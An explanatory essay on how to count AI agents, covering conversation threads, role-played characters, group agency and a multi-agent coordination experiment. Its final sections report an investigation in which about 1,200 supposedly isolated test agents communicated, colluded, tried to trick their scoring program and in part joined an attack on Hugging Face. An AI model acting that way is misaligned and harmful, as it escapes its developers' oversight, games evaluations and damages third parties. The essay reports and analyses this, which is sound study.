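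A conversation, a product and a whole company might all behave as if they believed something, so quasi-beliefs alone cannot determine the unit. Congdon reports that Chalmers therefore argues separately for the conversation. Chalmers rejects the weights because they are only numbers until hardware computes with them, and a running copy because conversations move between machines. A "virtual instance", a single implementation of the model that several machines carry on over time, avoids the second problem, but a user can switch models halfway through and still seem to have the same conversational partner.

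Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. An instance's successor is the instance that receives the conversation's history, including the latest exchange, as its context. Only the time each instance spends on this conversation counts as part of the thread. If a user gives her name to machine A and machine B writes the next reply, B can use the name because the history contains it. The instances on A and B belong to the same thread, even if A is already answering somebody else.

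Chalmers compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which one body has two sets of memories, one for work and one for home. Someone who thinks personal identity depends on the body will count one person, while someone who thinks it depends on memory and other psychological connections may count two. Chalmers leans towards the second view for both people and AI.

Congdon accepts the thread as a useful idea but doubts that it is a natural unit. Some models process each token with a different subset of their weights, and a programmer could in principle alternate between two models at each token. Congdon has not tested this but expects that the text would still read coherently, and concludes that threads exist at most at the level of single tokens.

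This account explains well how a reply comes about, but the thread, a longer unit, is still useful for questions about memory. To explain why the tenth reply contains a name from the first message, an analyst has to follow the history across all the tokens in between. That history keeps the name available, whichever weights process it.

Threads can also branch. If a user asks for two alternative replies and continues from both, the two conversations share a history up to that point and then diverge. With compaction, the next instance receives a summary instead of the full history. By the strict definition the thread ends there, although the user may not notice. An analyst who cares about memory can test which facts remain after compaction without deciding whether the thread ended.

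The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that users have a lasting conversational partner and calls the impression of one the "persistent interlocutor illusion". *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a commentary on his manifesto, reports that he suggests, among other things, training users and having models step out of character. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* counters with Chalmers's argument that an Amazon shopping cart is still the same cart when the customer returns, even though machines around the world maintain it.

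The comparison with a shopping cart shows that something can persist even when it moves between machines. But a cart only has to keep a list, and a conversation can persist in the same limited sense by keeping its text. The saved text does not support a user's belief that somebody has been waiting for her since yesterday, because any computation for the thread may not be running between her messages.

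### Characters that a model can play

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 describing a chatbot as playing a role. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it. Suppose a model has answered that its object is an animal and larger than a dog. If the user asks for the object and generates the reply several times, it may be a horse once and an elephant the next time, both of which fit the earlier answers. A person who had chosen a horse would say "horse" every time, whereas the model may never have chosen anything.

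In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), Shanahan writes that several characters may fit the conversation so far, in which case the model plays a distribution of them at once. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) develops this view and describes dialogue agents that can adopt an endless variety of personas. A second reply generated from the same point in the conversation might therefore express a different preference, so a single reply is weak evidence of what the agent prefers.

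The result of the twenty-questions test depends on what the system retains. A model that reasons before it answers may write "horse" in its hidden reasoning at the start, and every later reply can agree with that note if the harness keeps it. Without the note, the same model may again name different animals. The researcher therefore has to specify whether the hidden reasoning is part of the conversation.

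Congdon describes the usual assistant as a default scenario, from which a prompt can move the model to a very different character. One can describe this as a choice among characters based on the text so far. If, to use invented numbers, training favours a helpful assistant over a villain by 19 to 1, and a conversation opens with words 40 times as likely in a villain's scene as in an assistant's, the odds become 40 to 19 for the villain, a probability of about 68%. Experiments on a real model's internal activity would have to test whether it computes anything like this.

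Congdon argues that if one prompt can reverse a quasi-belief, it is closer to a prediction about a context than to a psychological state. This objection is strong against anyone who attributes the opinions of a villain the model plays to the weights, but weaker against someone who attributes them to the villain, because a character can want things that the actor does not.

Congdon asks whether a user who interrupts a friendly conversation and tells the model to output only code now has a different interlocutor. The thread continues because the history is still there, but the character has changed. A researcher would follow the thread to find out whether the user's name is still available, but would study the character and what triggers it to find out whether the friendly opinions will come back.

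A character can also recur in conversations that share no history. By Dennett's standard for real patterns, a character is worth recognising if naming it shortens the description of what the model writes. "The polite assistant" easily meets this standard when it predicts the tone of thousands of replies, but this does not imply that the assistant remembers any of them.

### When the whole has more agency than its parts

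A model with tools can act as well as state preferences. With access to a user's computer, it can run a command that deletes a real file, whereas a character in a story can only say that it has deleted one. An investigator of such a deletion needs to include the model's tools and permissions inside the boundary and needs a record of who supplied them. The developer trained the weights, but another firm may have given the model permission to delete files without asking, and the user may have written the instruction.

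Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that such a combination can have agency that its parts lack. They build on the test from *Discovering Agents* and define "functional agency" by three conditions:

- The system generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how actions relate to outcomes.
- It adapts when that relation changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

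Each condition comes in degrees. Miehling and colleagues say that a thermostat has no model of outcomes and does not adapt. They say that a language model has learned associations between prompts and responses, and that it adapts to its context. People rank highest because they can imagine what would have happened otherwise and revise how they learn.

In a simple example of a group, one agent breaks up a task and sets a goal for a second agent. Each agent can choose how to pursue the goal it receives, but the pair also sets one of its own goals. This difference comes partly from moving the boundary. The second agent's goal is an input when that agent alone is the system, but an internal variable when the pair is the system, just as the temperature is an input to the thermostat but not to the whole heated room.

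A different example supports their claim better. Suppose a model plays the mouse's game once in each of 100 separate conversations. It has no record of earlier rounds, so it cannot respond when the cheese moves. A short program can count where the cheese turned up but cannot choose a side. If the program adds its recent counts to each prompt, the two together can switch from right to left, although neither could adapt alone.

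Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that such gains are not automatic. They draw their mechanisms for more advanced abilities, such as causal reasoning, largely from research on brains, children and human teams, and they report no experiment with AI agents. Their paper makes group agency plausible but does not settle how to detect it.

### A guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a way to measure whether a group has structure of its own. In the paper's game, each agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and do not know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

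Suppose ten agents must each say a number so that the total is 53. If they all say 5, the total is 50. If they all then say 6, it is 60, and identical agents can alternate between the two forever. They succeed if seven say 5 and three say 6, so they need to behave differently from one another without being able to agree on who says which number.

Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

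One of his measures asks whether the group's present error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do. Let V be the group's error now, V′ its error in the next round, and X₁ to Xₙ the agents' guesses, each measured as a deviation from an equal share of the target. With I for mutual information, the score is

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)].

For example, suppose two switches are each on or off at random, and V records whether they match. If a match is always followed by a match and a mismatch by a mismatch, V gives one bit about V′. Neither switch alone gives any, so S is 1. Now suppose the switches always have the same position, which never changes, and V records that position. V again gives one bit, but so does each switch, so S is 1 − 2 = −1. A negative score can therefore come from agents that coordinate by all doing the same thing.

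Riedl also measured how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| Prompt | Is S above its shuffled baseline? | Do three agents' guesses predict the next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | no (p = 0.97) |
| Personas | yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | no (p = 0.85) |
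| Personas and thinking about others | yes (p = 0.02) | yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

Agents with personas also differed more consistently from one another, and the third prompt increased these differences. But three agents together predicted the next error no better than the best pair among them, so the third prompt seems to have aligned the agents without creating a structure that requires three of them.

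The results are weak evidence about any single group. In a separate test of S against shuffled data, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about 5% if the test were well calibrated. The evidence appeared only when Riedl combined the p-values from many groups, so an engineer with one group of agents could not rely on this test to tell whether the group was more than a collection.

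The third prompt did not clearly make groups better at the game either, as success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy (information that agents provide only jointly) nor redundancy (information that several of them share) predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl did not try to show that ten agents beat one, and he points out that very simple systems can have this kind of structure. The two switches, for example, score a full bit but have no goal.

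### Twelve hundred agents and one attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, agents that should have been isolated from one another began to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they hoped to learn how to trick the program that scored them.

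Counting each run as one agent, because each had its own task and memory, gives about 1,200 agents. Counting sets of weights gives at least two, since Greenblatt attributes most of the activity to an unreleased OpenAI model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst could also count the names on the message board. The investigators were at first unsure that each name meant one agent, but became more confident once they could use fuller records to trace almost any message to its writer. Even so, one agent accidentally posted under another's name.

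Describing each agent separately would leave out much of the explanation. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that would help others. Judged alone, such an agent looks incompetent and would be scored as a failure. Wijk and colleagues also found that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Conventions outlasted the agents that invented them, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted some of these conventions.

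A description of the group would leave out who did what. One coordinator sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment later called off its own because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. Another agent refused to take part in the attack and called it malicious, according to a passage quoted in LessWrong's discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*.

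The participation rate also depends on which agents are counted. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack, or about 58%. But more than 90% joined among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began and were still active. Refusal was therefore rarer than the first figure implies. These numbers are estimates, partly because the investigators used AI programs to sort through very long records.

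### Evidence for treating the group as one agent

Agents that coordinate can still be separate agents, just as tennis partners are separate players. The agents shared most of their training and faced similar tasks, so many might have tried the same thing without exchanging messages. An experimenter could test this by running the same agents in a sealed simulation with and without the message board. If the joint projects disappeared without the board, communication rather than similar weights would explain them.

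The group should also keep working when its members change. In one case, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over, and the first agent accepted this when it returned. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July, including the runs of every central coordinator of the attack that investigators had identified. The lack of useful results also contributed to the fall, so it does not show that the group depended on those few agents.

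Recruiters in the self-sacrificing experiments often approached agents that had little to lose, because their budget was nearly spent or they thought they could no longer score. This weakens what looks like the best evidence of a group goal, that a member gave something up for the rest. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers, which an analyst can describe as a preference of each agent.

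Riedl's measures would be hard to apply here. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while 1,200 form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three. These agents also kept starting and stopping. A more practical test would change what the group's joint work achieves without changing any member's own task or reward. If the members then redivided the work to serve the joint result, even when this significantly lowered their own scores, a group goal would predict their behaviour better than 1,200 separate goals. The investigation did not include such a test, and its findings fit a large team with several coordinators at least as well as a single agent.
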